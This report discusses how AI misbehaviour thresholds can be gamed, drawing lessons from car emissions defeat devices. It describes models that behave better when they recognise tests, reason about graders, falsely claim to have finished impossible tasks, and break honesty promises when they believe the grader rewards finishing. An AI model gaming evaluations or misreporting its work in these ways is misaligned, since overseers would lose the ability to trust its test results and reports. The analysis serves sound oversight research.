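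Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can accidentally train against the chain of thought (CoT) in many ways. Monitors can rely on the CoT only if training has not rewarded the model for making it look good. The same applies to any measurement that a developer intends to keep separate from training.

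The standard protection is to keep a development set of scenarios, which the team can use as often as it likes, and a certification set, which it uses only once, after freezing the model.

### Submitting the best of many versions

Developers usually finish with several candidate versions of a model. If they test them all and submit the one with the best score, that score will be partly luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a true misbehaviour rate of 1 in 500, twice the example threshold, and the company tests each on 2,995 tasks. A typical version fails six times, but there is a 72% chance that at least one fails no more than twice. That version's measured rate would be below 0.07%, so it would pass a rule based only on the measured rate.

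Singh and colleagues found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, which let some companies test model versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, Google had 10 over the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories had none.

To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is what chance would produce, but a company that published only the higher score would still have moved ahead of four other models.

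Researchers at Cohere, which competes with the companies the study criticised, led the work. They could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so how much Meta gained is unknown. The statistical problem doesn't depend on Meta's case. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a company testing 100 candidate updates, all slightly worse than the rule allowed. Each test had a 5% risk of a false pass, and the company released an update if any passed. It released a harmful update in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% risk among the candidates cut this to 3.0%.

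With 100 candidates and a limit of 1 in 1,000, that correction raises the number of clean runs each candidate needs from 2,995 to 7,598. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing one candidate on development data, freezing it and certifying it once on new data. The company can compare as many versions as it likes before certification and still need only 2,995 clean runs. If the candidate fails, the company keeps its existing model.

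### Retesting after a failure

A company whose model fails can also simply try again. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a model exactly at the threshold, the chance of at least one pass in k independent tests is

1 − 0.95^k

For 20 tests, this is 64%. The table uses the test that requires 2,995 clean runs.

| Attempts | Agent at 1 in 1,000 passes at least once | Agent at 1 in 500 passes at least once |
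|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 22% |

Retesting mostly helps models just above the threshold. An agent whose misbehaviour rate is twice the limit needs about 20 attempts to match a borderline agent's chance of passing in one. These figures assume that each attempt uses new scenarios. If the company reuses the old ones after fixing the failures it saw, the second test is much easier.

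Banning retests would be too harsh. An agent whose true misbehaviour rate is half the threshold passes this test only 22% of the time, so such agents usually fail by chance. A company may also have fixed its model since the last attempt. The regulator therefore has to distinguish changed models from unchanged ones. If the model is unchanged, the regulator should add the new runs to the old ones and analyse them together using a sequential method such as Wald's, because the earlier failures are still valid evidence. A changed model can start again, but each new attempt should count towards a limit on the overall chance of a false pass.

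### Public scores compared with fresh ones

Several studies have looked for overfitting by comparing scores on published prompts with scores on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters, and all of them scored lower on newly written prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points, although the new prompts may simply have been harder.

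*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) reports a similar comparison of 14 language models. It replaced the prompts in a 2024 suite of harmful requests and used the same grader for both versions. On English prompts, safety scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.06 on average. Kimi K2 dropped from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. Ten models would have met a threshold of 0.65 on the old prompts, and six on the new ones.

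Overfitting cannot explain all of that difference, because the new prompts were meant to be more effective. Some open with an appeal to authority. Two models had perfect scores on both versions only because a filter blocked every request before it reached them, so their results don't measure how the models themselves behave.

Researchers can separate contamination from difficulty by contaminating models deliberately. *CleanScore* (2026) compares the scores of 74 differently trained copies of a small Llama model on public questions and on reworded versions of them. Models trained on the test questions scored 0.187 higher on the public version, while those trained only on legitimate practice material scored 0.012 lower. When the reworded questions had leaked into training instead, models scored 0.091 lower on the public version, so a small gap is reassuring only if the reworded questions have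 stayed secret.

Other results suggest that overfitting is far from universal. *GIM* (2026) tested 47 model configurations on reasoning across several kinds of knowledge. Scores on the public and private halves of the test had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model had a visible advantage on the public half. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models on original and reworded questions, and none moved more than three places in the ranking. As with grader cutoffs, however, a stable ranking does not make an absolute limit reliable, because contamination that raises every model's score equally lets too many models pass. Both studies also measured capability rather than misbehaviour, and no company needed a particular score on those tests to release its model.

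A regulator could use the gap between public and secret failure rates as a warning sign by writing one pool of scenarios and splitting it at random into a public half and a secret half. The halves would then be equally difficult, apart from chance. Suppose an agent fails 2 of 5,000 public scenarios and 12 of 5,000 secret ones. If its true failure rate were the same on both, chance would favour the public half by at least this much less than 1% of the time. The regulator should base its verdict on the secret half and ask the company to explain the gap. Testing both halves roughly doubles the number of runs.

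### Secret and fresh scenarios

Secret scenarios stop a company from training on the exact test, as long as they stay secret. Keeping them secret is difficult when the company runs the model on its own servers, because it can record every prompt the testers send. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who hosted their own models could collect all the prompts those models received on Chatbot Arena. Testers have to either run the model on computers the company cannot monitor or treat each scenario as public after using it.

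*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies hold the test scenarios and control access to them. This would also prevent a company from grading itself on a secret test. However, restricting access means fewer people can spot badly written scenarios.

Keeping a test secret doesn't help if it measures the wrong things. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, their customers, investors and a regulator. It compares public benchmarks with ones whose questions and weightings are secret. In the simulation, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weightings rewarded. The paper uses this highly simplified model to suggest hypotheses, not to predict what real companies would do.

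Writing new scenarios for every test offers stronger protection, but rewording the old ones is not enough. *CleanScore* cites an experiment that tried twenty ways of updating a benchmark on ten models and five sets of questions. No method that preserved the questions' meaning gave significantly better protection than the original benchmark across all five sets. Testers therefore need many new situations. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, a limit of 1 in 1,000 required 693 scenarios with ten clean runs each. At two hours per scenario, writing them would take almost 1,400 hours for one test.

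Changing the scenarios also makes results harder to compare. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help to spread false claims, adds material continually. The models added most recently had only about a week of results, so their error margins were visibly wider than those of models tracked for longer. New scenarios may also be harder or easier. Running an older reference model on each new set would show how much the difficulty had changed, but would require more runs.

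A company with an existing service can replay past conversations as test scenarios instead of writing new ones. A regulator could require the company to freeze its model first and then draw conversations from the following week, so the company could not have seen them or used them during training. An outsider would still have to check that the company drew the sample fairly.

### Scenario generators

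Language models can also write the scenarios. In Anthropic's Petri, the tool used for one of the rankings in the previous section, an "auditor" model simulates situations for the model under test and a "judge" model scores the results. *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios to the tool's public library. In May, Anthropic released version 3.0 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

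Petri explores many kinds of behaviour, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and any examples, and works out what the test should look for.
2. It invents scenarios, including the user, the model's instructions and the available tools.
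3. Another model plays the user and the tools while the tested model responds.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and those at or above a cutoff of 7 count as showing the behaviour.

Bloom stores all its settings in a file called a seed. Running the same seed again produces different scenarios about the same behaviour. Tests of four behaviours on 16 models took a few days to design and generate. In nine out of ten cases, Bloom distinguished normal models from ones instructed to behave oddly. In the tenth, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the one with instructions.

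However, the choice of generator affects the measured rate. In one test, the altered model was meant to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. Its score was about six points higher than the normal model's when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. A threshold rule would have to specify the model for each role and be recalibrated whenever any of them changed. The published suites had 100 conversations each, so finding no misbehaviour in a suite would support an upper limit of about 3% on the rate. Bloom's scenarios are also designed to provoke the behaviour, so the result is a stress-test score, not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

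The companies being tested can also use a public generator. Bloom now runs on top of Petri, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* includes definitions of more than 20 behaviours, including blackmail and resistance to shutdown. A developer could generate thousands of scenarios from these definitions and train on them, much as Anthropic did with its own invented scenarios for Sonnet 4.5. The model would then be familiar with the test's style and subject, though not with the exact test. Regulators could reduce this risk by writing their own seeds, keeping them secret until after the test, and changing the generating model from time to time.

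### Limits on attempts and a register of tests

The simplest way to limit retesting is to cap the total risk of a false pass, which Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing among attempts in advance. With three attempts and a total risk of 5%, each attempt would have a 1.67% risk and require 4,093 runs without a failure. An agent that fails at half the threshold rate would have a 34% chance of passing at least one attempt. The same agent would have a 57% chance of passing a single test of 10,511 runs that allows up to five failures, and that test also has a 5% risk of passing an agent at the threshold. A company with a good agent would therefore have a better chance of passing with one large test than with three small ones.

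A regulator could also allow unlimited attempts but make each one stricter than the last. If the risk of passing a model that should fail is 2.5% on the first attempt and 1.25% on the second, halving each time, the total never reaches 5%. Companies could keep improving and retesting a model that failed, but the number of clean runs needed would rise from 3,688 on the first attempt to 4,380 on the second and 5,073 on the third.

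Either scheme depends on an honest count of attempts. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each company can have at a time, for example to three. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers of research papers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. OpenAI's team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes this practice as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

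A useful register would record each certification test before it starts, including the exact model, its instructions and tools, the planned number of runs and the decision rule. The result would be added later, even if the company abandoned the test halfway. Otherwise a company could stop whenever the early runs looked bad and start again without using up an attempt. Companies may not want competitors to learn about unreleased models, so the entries could stay sealed until the model is released.

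A company can privately rehearse on a public test suite as often as it likes, so a register of test attempts cannot cover those runs. If an independent body keeps the test scenarios secret, the company has to request each test and the body can count the requests. Secrecy and registration therefore work much better together than separately. Companies do not need to register experiments on development data, so the register adds no paperwork to ordinary engineering.

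### Whether a secret test can be fair

A company whose model fails a secret test could reasonably complain that it did not know what the model had to do and cannot check whether the scenarios were sound. The second complaint is serious. Outside researchers were able to find faults in 18% of DeceptionBench's scenarios because they could read them, and a regulator's scenarios might be no better.

Publishing everything except the test's current scenarios solves much of the problem. The company can know the definition of a failure, the kinds of task and their weights, the rules for drawing scenarios, the grader, the number of runs and the decision rule. It can also practise on retired scenarios. School exams work in much the same way, with a public syllabus and past papers but a new paper that stays secret until the exam.

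The company also needs a way to appeal. After a failed test, it could see the runs that counted against it and ask an independent reviewer to strike out any faulty scenario. A model that failed the test of 19,440 runs by reaching its thirteenth failure would expose at most 13 scenarios, which the testers could retire. But a company will challenge only the scenarios its model failed, so if the reviewer struck out just those runs, appeals would lower every measured rate. The testers should also have a random sample of the passed scenarios reviewed to the same standard, and replace all the faulty scenarios with new draws.

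*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends rotating test methods and disclosing the secret parts of a test in stages, instead of relying on one fixed test. It treats these as partial remedies, because a developer can train against any method once it is public, and a model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

Publishing the sampling rules lets a company train on similar tasks. This is harmful if the rules cover a narrower range of situations than users will create, as the blackmail scenarios did. If they cover the full range of real work, training an agent to report honestly on such tasks achieves what the rule was meant to achieve.

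## What the car emissions scandals showed about testing

Regulators have long enforced limits on car emissions with tests published in detail, so car makers know in advance how their cars will be tested. Some wrote software that cheated the test. Others stayed within the rules but tuned their cars to the test, which also left the official figures well below emissions on the road.

### The laboratory cycle

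To sell a new type of car in the United States, a manufacturer must submit test results to the EPA and obtain a certificate. The standard test takes place in a laboratory on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a drive cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust.

Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) point out in *From Laboratory to Road* that controlled conditions make results reproducible and comparable, which is a good reason to fix the schedule. If every car follows the same speeds, a difference between two results should come from the cars.

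The same regularity makes the test easy to recognise. A car on a dynamometer follows a published schedule that no one would match by chance on a real road, and its driver doesn't need to steer. The car's computer can detect both signs from its own sensors.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses the exhaust as the car drives. They drove five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road, and took one car on a trip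 of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times. The third was at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times as much. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) also ran the two worst cars through the official test cycle in its laboratory. Both passed, one at about half the limit and the other at just over a third.

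Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for faults and found none. They also ran the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered the readings, because emissions are usually highest after a cold start. On flat stretches of motorway at a steady 120 km/h, the car driven to Washington met the limit. Its equipment could evidently clean the exhaust on a real road, but usually didn't. The laboratory test had measured something like a capability, but people's exposure to the exhaust depended on how the car usually behaved.

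The researchers drew conclusions only about the three cars they had tested, which were too few to estimate an average for all diesels. But cars of one type run largely the same software, so a large discrepancy in one was a good reason to investigate the rest. Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) reported that the two worst cars were a 2012 Volkswagen Jetta and a 2013 Volkswagen Passat.

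### How Volkswagen's software worked

According to a statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the US Department of Justice, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and still make a car that enough people would buy, so the engineers adapted software from Audi, a subsidiary, to recognise the official drive cycles. The car ran in a mode that met the limit during a test and otherwise switched to one that cleaned the exhaust much less.

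Some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor decided to continue and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

By 2012, parts of the exhaust system were failing in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that the software sometimes stayed in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the equipment. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test, and they added the angle of the steering wheel to the signals used to detect tests. Volkswagen installed this version in new cars, and in existing ones during maintenance, telling customers that the update was an improvement.

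Volkswagen learned of the West Virginia results in March 2014. For more than a year, it gave CARB false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems, and offered fixes that did not address the cause. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. The company admitted to the software two weeks later.

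The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. It covered roughly 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A second notice, in November, covered larger engines, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, a combined total of about $7,300 per vehicle. It had already agreed to a separate multi-billion-dollar settlement over the smaller engines.

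### The truck engines of 1998

American regulators had dealt with a similar case 17 years earlier. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) describes charges against seven makers of heavy diesel engines, which together held 95% of the US market. Their engines met the limit in the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times as much nitrogen oxide on the highway. The government estimated that the makers had sold 1.3 million of these engines, and that the engines' excess emissions in 1998 alone came to 6% of all nitrogen oxides from US vehicles and industry. The makers agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties.

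The test simulated stop-and-go city driving, Heavy Duty Trucking reported, and these engines switched to a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds, so they did not need to detect that they were in a laboratory. The makers denied breaking the law. According to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*, they felt betrayed because, they said, the agency had known about the designs. A notice in the Federal Register (1998) records the government's allegation that the makers had not adequately disclosed the software.

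Whether the truck makers cheated or merely optimised is harder to tell than it is with Volkswagen, because saving fuel is a legitimate aim, while Volkswagen's software had no purpose but to detect the test. The trucks' excess emissions had the same effect on the air whatever the makers intended. They were possible because the test left out highway driving, which is common, so any maker that tuned its engines for fuel economy had little reason to control emissions there.

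The settlement required the makers to pass additional tests designed to catch new devices of this kind, but it did not prevent the same problem in cars. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for such devices in its compliance checks from then on.

### Lawful tuning

A carmaker can also lower its test results without breaking any rules. Tietge and colleagues compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million European cars. New cars emitted about 8% more than their official figures in 2001 and 39% more in 2017. Over that period, the official average fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Estimated road emissions fell by only about 10%, from 182 to 163 grams, which is little more than a third of the official reduction.

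Earlier reports in the series had ruled out changes in driving style as the cause of the growing gap. Most of the growth came from optimising cars for the test and using loopholes in the procedure. For example, technicians set the resistance of the rollers to imitate air and tyre drag, using values submitted by the manufacturers, but independent testers measured higher drag. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to the manufacturers' low values, and another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. The test was also run with the air conditioning off.

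The gap between official and real-world emissions jumped whenever makers introduced a new generation of a car model, as one would expect if engineers tuned each design to the test. It also grew faster after the EU set binding targets in 2009, when official emissions began falling by about 3% a year instead of 1%. Makers that reported realistic figures were at a disadvantage because they had to spend more to meet the same target.

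An AI company that keeps adjusting its agent and rerunning a public test suite until the agent passes is in much the same position as these carmakers. Each adjustment may be defensible, and no employee has to lie, so prosecuting cheats would leave most of this kind of error in place.

Europe replaced the old test cycle with a more realistic one from 2017, which reduced the gap but did not close it. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, used readings from fuel meters inside about 8 million cars. Cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that do not plug in, emitted 18% more CO2 than their official figures if registered in 2021 and 19% more if registered in 2023.

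Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figures, mainly because the test greatly overestimates how much people drive on electricity. The test can measure a car's emissions correctly in both electric and petrol mode and still get the average wrong because it weights the two modes incorrectly. The weights for an agent's short and long tasks can be wrong in the same way.

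### Tests on the road

Volkswagen was the clearest case of cheating, but high emissions on the road were common. Across 11 major vehicle markets, diesel cars and vans that had passed in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit on the road, according to ICCT (2017). Europe was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. Members of the European Commission's working group on such a test supplied most of the European data in ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips.

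The road test uses portable equipment like West Virginia's. Traffic, weather and hills vary, so a car's software cannot rely on a known schedule of speeds, but the results are also less repeatable. The Commission allowed for this by multiplying the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor" to set the road limit. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides was 80 milligrams per kilometre. A 2016 regulation set the road limit at 168 for a transitional period (a factor of 2.1) and at 120 after that (a factor of 1.5).

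Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged these factors in court. The mayor of Paris had called them a "license to pollute", according to BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling*. In December 2018, the EU's General Court ruled for the cities, as EUbusiness reported. It held that the Commission had no power to change the limit, because the limit was an essential part of the law. The court added that even if technical uncertainty justified some adjustment, a difference this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

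The higher Court of Justice overturned that judgment in January 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Court rules inadmissible action of three European capitals against EU law*, it found that the cities could not bring the case because the regulation did not directly concern them. The court therefore did not rule on whether the factors were too generous.

A conformity factor gives the manufacturer the benefit of measurement error. Applied to a limit of 1 in 1,000 false reports, a factor of 2.1 would let a company pass with a measured rate of 1 in 476. The fourfold margin suggested earlier for forecasts from past conversations does the opposite, requiring the company to show a rate below 1 in 4,000. The stricter approach suits release decisions, where the company should carry the burden of proof. A factor in the company's favour is easier to defend when a regulator is deciding whether to punish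 the company, but the regulator should base it on the instrument's measured error. If the factor also includes a concession to industry, nobody can tell how much of it reflects uncertainty.

Road tests still require decisions about which driving to count. ICCT (2020) found that US heavy trucks emitted almost four times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of work in urban driving as over the whole route. For European trucks, the urban figure was twice the whole-route figure. A truck with an acceptable average can therefore pollute heavily in the streets where most people live. Official checks on trucks in use also have rules on which data are valid, and these rules can affect whether a truck passes.

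The fuel meters reduce the need to choose a route, because they record all of a car's driving. The EU has required them in new combustion and hybrid cars since 2021. The Euro 7 standard required new models to send the readings to the manufacturer wirelessly from 29 November 2026. The Commission also has to consider adjusting each manufacturer's results if the gap grows. Díaz and colleagues favour lowering a manufacturer's future targets in proportion to the excess, which would remove much of the reward for tuning a car to the test. However, the meters record fuel and energy, so they do not replace road tests for nitrogen oxides.

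### What counts as a defeat device

US law can treat part of a car's design as a defeat device without proof that the car recognises a test. The definition in Volkswagen's plea agreement starts with any element of design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and changes how the emissions controls work. Manufacturers have to disclose and justify each of these elements. An element is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless the official test substantially covers those conditions, the element protects the vehicle from damage or accident, or the engine needs it to start.

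The protection exception is necessary because some emissions controls can harm an engine in extreme conditions, but it is also a loophole, since almost any reduction in emissions control spares some part from wear. EU law has a similar ban and exception, and the Court of Justice has read the exception narrowly. In December 2020, it ruled that a device must protect against sudden and exceptional damage to qualify, so slowing wear or clogging is not enough. In July 2022, it considered Volkswagen software that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C. It held that a device cannot qualify if it would have to operate for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

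Investigators can also look for defeat devices without reading any code. The ICCT reassessed about 1,400 tests that European authorities had run in controlled settings. It set one emissions threshold for suspicious results and a higher one, usually three or four times the limit, at which it considered a prohibited device almost certain. Emissions exceeded the suspicious threshold in 85% of tests on cars built to the Euro 5 standard and in 77% of tests on Euro 6 cars approved before road testing began. Across the ICCT's sources, 40% to 75% of tests and vehicle averages reached the higher threshold. Worn parts or poor design can also raise emissions, so one bad result is weaker evidence than a pattern across many cars of the same type.

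### Intent and AI models

Prosecutors could prove Volkswagen's intent because people had written the software, argued about it in emails and meetings, and destroyed documents afterwards. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty* lists charges, including conspiracy to defraud and obstruction of justice, that depend on such evidence.

An AI model can behave better in tests than in use without anyone having planned it. For example, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be safer, the model still misbehaved in situations unlike its tests. A model may also learn during training to recognise tests and behave differently in them. A ban on deliberate cheating would miss both cases, because no one would have programmed or approved the difference in behaviour.

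A rule for AI should therefore borrow the effects-based part of defeat-device law. If a model's misbehaviour rate in ordinary use exceeds the limit by more than measurement error can explain, the model should fail, whatever the cause. The company's intent should affect only the penalty. Exceptions should be narrow, and the company should declare them before the test. For example, a company might justify a higher rate during a brief emergency in which its monitoring software fails, but not whenever its servers are busy.

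The duty to disclose carries over to AI only in part. An AI company can list the software it has built around a model, such as filters, instructions that differ between testers and customers, or a system that sends some requests to a cheaper model. A regulator should require that list, because a company could use any of these as carmakers used defeat devices. But the company cannot list every cue the model has learned to respond to, since nobody can reliably read these from its weights. Only comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in use would reveal their effect.

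That comparison is harder when the difference is smaller. Suppose an agent passes a test with a limit of 1 false report in 1,000 tasks, but its rate in real use is 15 times the limit, matching the low end of the range for the worst West Virginia car. A tester who checked about 260 real tasks would have a 90% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the agent was over the limit. If the real rate were only 39% above the limit, like European carbon dioxide emissions in 2017, the tester would need nearly 70,000 tasks to have the same chance. Outsiders with a small budget can detect a gap as large as Volkswagen's, but they will usually need the company's own data to detect smaller gaps caused by tuning.

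AI is also harder for outsiders to test than cars were for West Virginia's researchers. Volkswagen could not see where the researchers drove a car or change it during the trip. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see every request and replace the model overnight. An outside tester can open an ordinary customer account, but the results will reflect what customers get only if the company cannot tell which account is the tester's.

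## Models that recognise tests

A model that learns to recognise tests can behave better during them than in deployment, even if nobody deliberately built in a defeat device. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness".

If awareness changes behaviour, the measured misbehaviour rate is a mixture of two rates:

measured rate = a × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

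Here *a* is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Models seem to reason about graders or oversight very rarely while serving users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. The misbehaviour rate in test runs without suspicion is therefore the one that resembles the rate in use.

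Suppose an agent makes false reports in 0.5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 0.1%. The agent appears to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 exactly, but users receive five times as many false reports as the limit allows. It would have a 5% chance of completing 2,995 test runs without a false report, compared with about one in 3 million if it recognised no tests.

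| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate if the true rate is 0.5% | Clean runs needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 0.25% | 5,990 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 14,975 |
| 95% | 0.025% | 59,900 |
| 99% | 0.005% | 299,500 |

The last column assumes that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so only the other runs provide evidence. It also assumes that the tester knows how often the model suspects a test, which is hard to find out.

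### How testers measure awareness

Testers can ask a model whether it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The blogger pytholic (2026) gives the scores as 0.830 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.921 for people on the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. But asking only shows whether a model can spot a test when someone raises the question, and the model may never consider the question otherwise.

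Reading the model's chain of thought comes closer to what happens in an ordinary run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model to mention unprompted that it might be in a test, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Such remarks are now common, as in Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

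A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so some researchers look at its internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. They recorded each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to "a real user" and the other to "an AI evaluator", and used the average difference as a probe. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 at telling real chat requests from the questions in MASK, the honesty test that xAI used.

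The models' answers rarely mentioned a test. Each model answered 1,000 MASK questions three times, and at least 93.9% of its answers showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested. Mentions of a test were not noticeably more common on the questions that the probe marked as most test-like. The correlation between probe scores and these mentions stayed below 0.19, about what a random direction in the model's activations produced.

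This could mean that models often recognise tests without saying so, or that the probe partly detects something else, since MASK questions differ from chat requests in style and subject. There is some evidence that the probe is related to tests. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity of four of the models in the test-like direction, at least three of them talked about evaluation more. Either way, counting spoken remarks and using a probe are not interchangeable, so a rule that uses "the awareness rate" has to specify how it is measured.

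*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a third measure, which Anthropic uses. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then gives a score from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that evaluation awareness shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

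### Training that teaches models to please the grader

Models can become more aware of being tested even when developers do not train them on safety tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a part of OpenAI's o3 training that was meant only to improve capabilities. It used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The share of alignment tests in which the output mentioned that the model might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment scenarios. More recent training runs have also produced more reasoning about grading and oversight.

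Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this wider habit metagaming, by analogy with a player who uses knowledge from outside a game to choose a move. A model might reason about whether hidden checks will run on its code, or whether anyone can see what it does. Training would encourage this because working out what the grader rewards helps a model earn a high score on almost any task.

One test that closely resembles the rule against false completion gives an agent an impossible programming job and checks whether the agent claims to have finished. In this test, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 62.1% of runs at the end of its capability training and in 58.3% after the later stages of training, which included alignment training.

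A model that reasons about the grader might still want to do what its developers intend. The two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to do it:

1. Write a set of documents which state that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
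2. Write a second set which states the reverse.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies hold opposite beliefs.
4. Give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest, and compare how often they break it.

The model's beliefs were changed by training because a capable model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or treat them as part of a test.

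A version of o3 from late in its capability training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding tests about style, the model's choices also matched the grader's supposed preference more as training went on. Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a copy trained to cheat on its tasks. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy.

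These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not measure the model that OpenAI released. They still raise a problem for a threshold on dishonesty, because a model would expect the grader in a dishonesty test to reward honesty. A model like the late version could score 9% on that test and behave far worse in a job where it expected credit for finishing. This could happen even if the model did not think it was being tested, as long as it guessed what the grader would reward.

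### Whether awareness changes the rate

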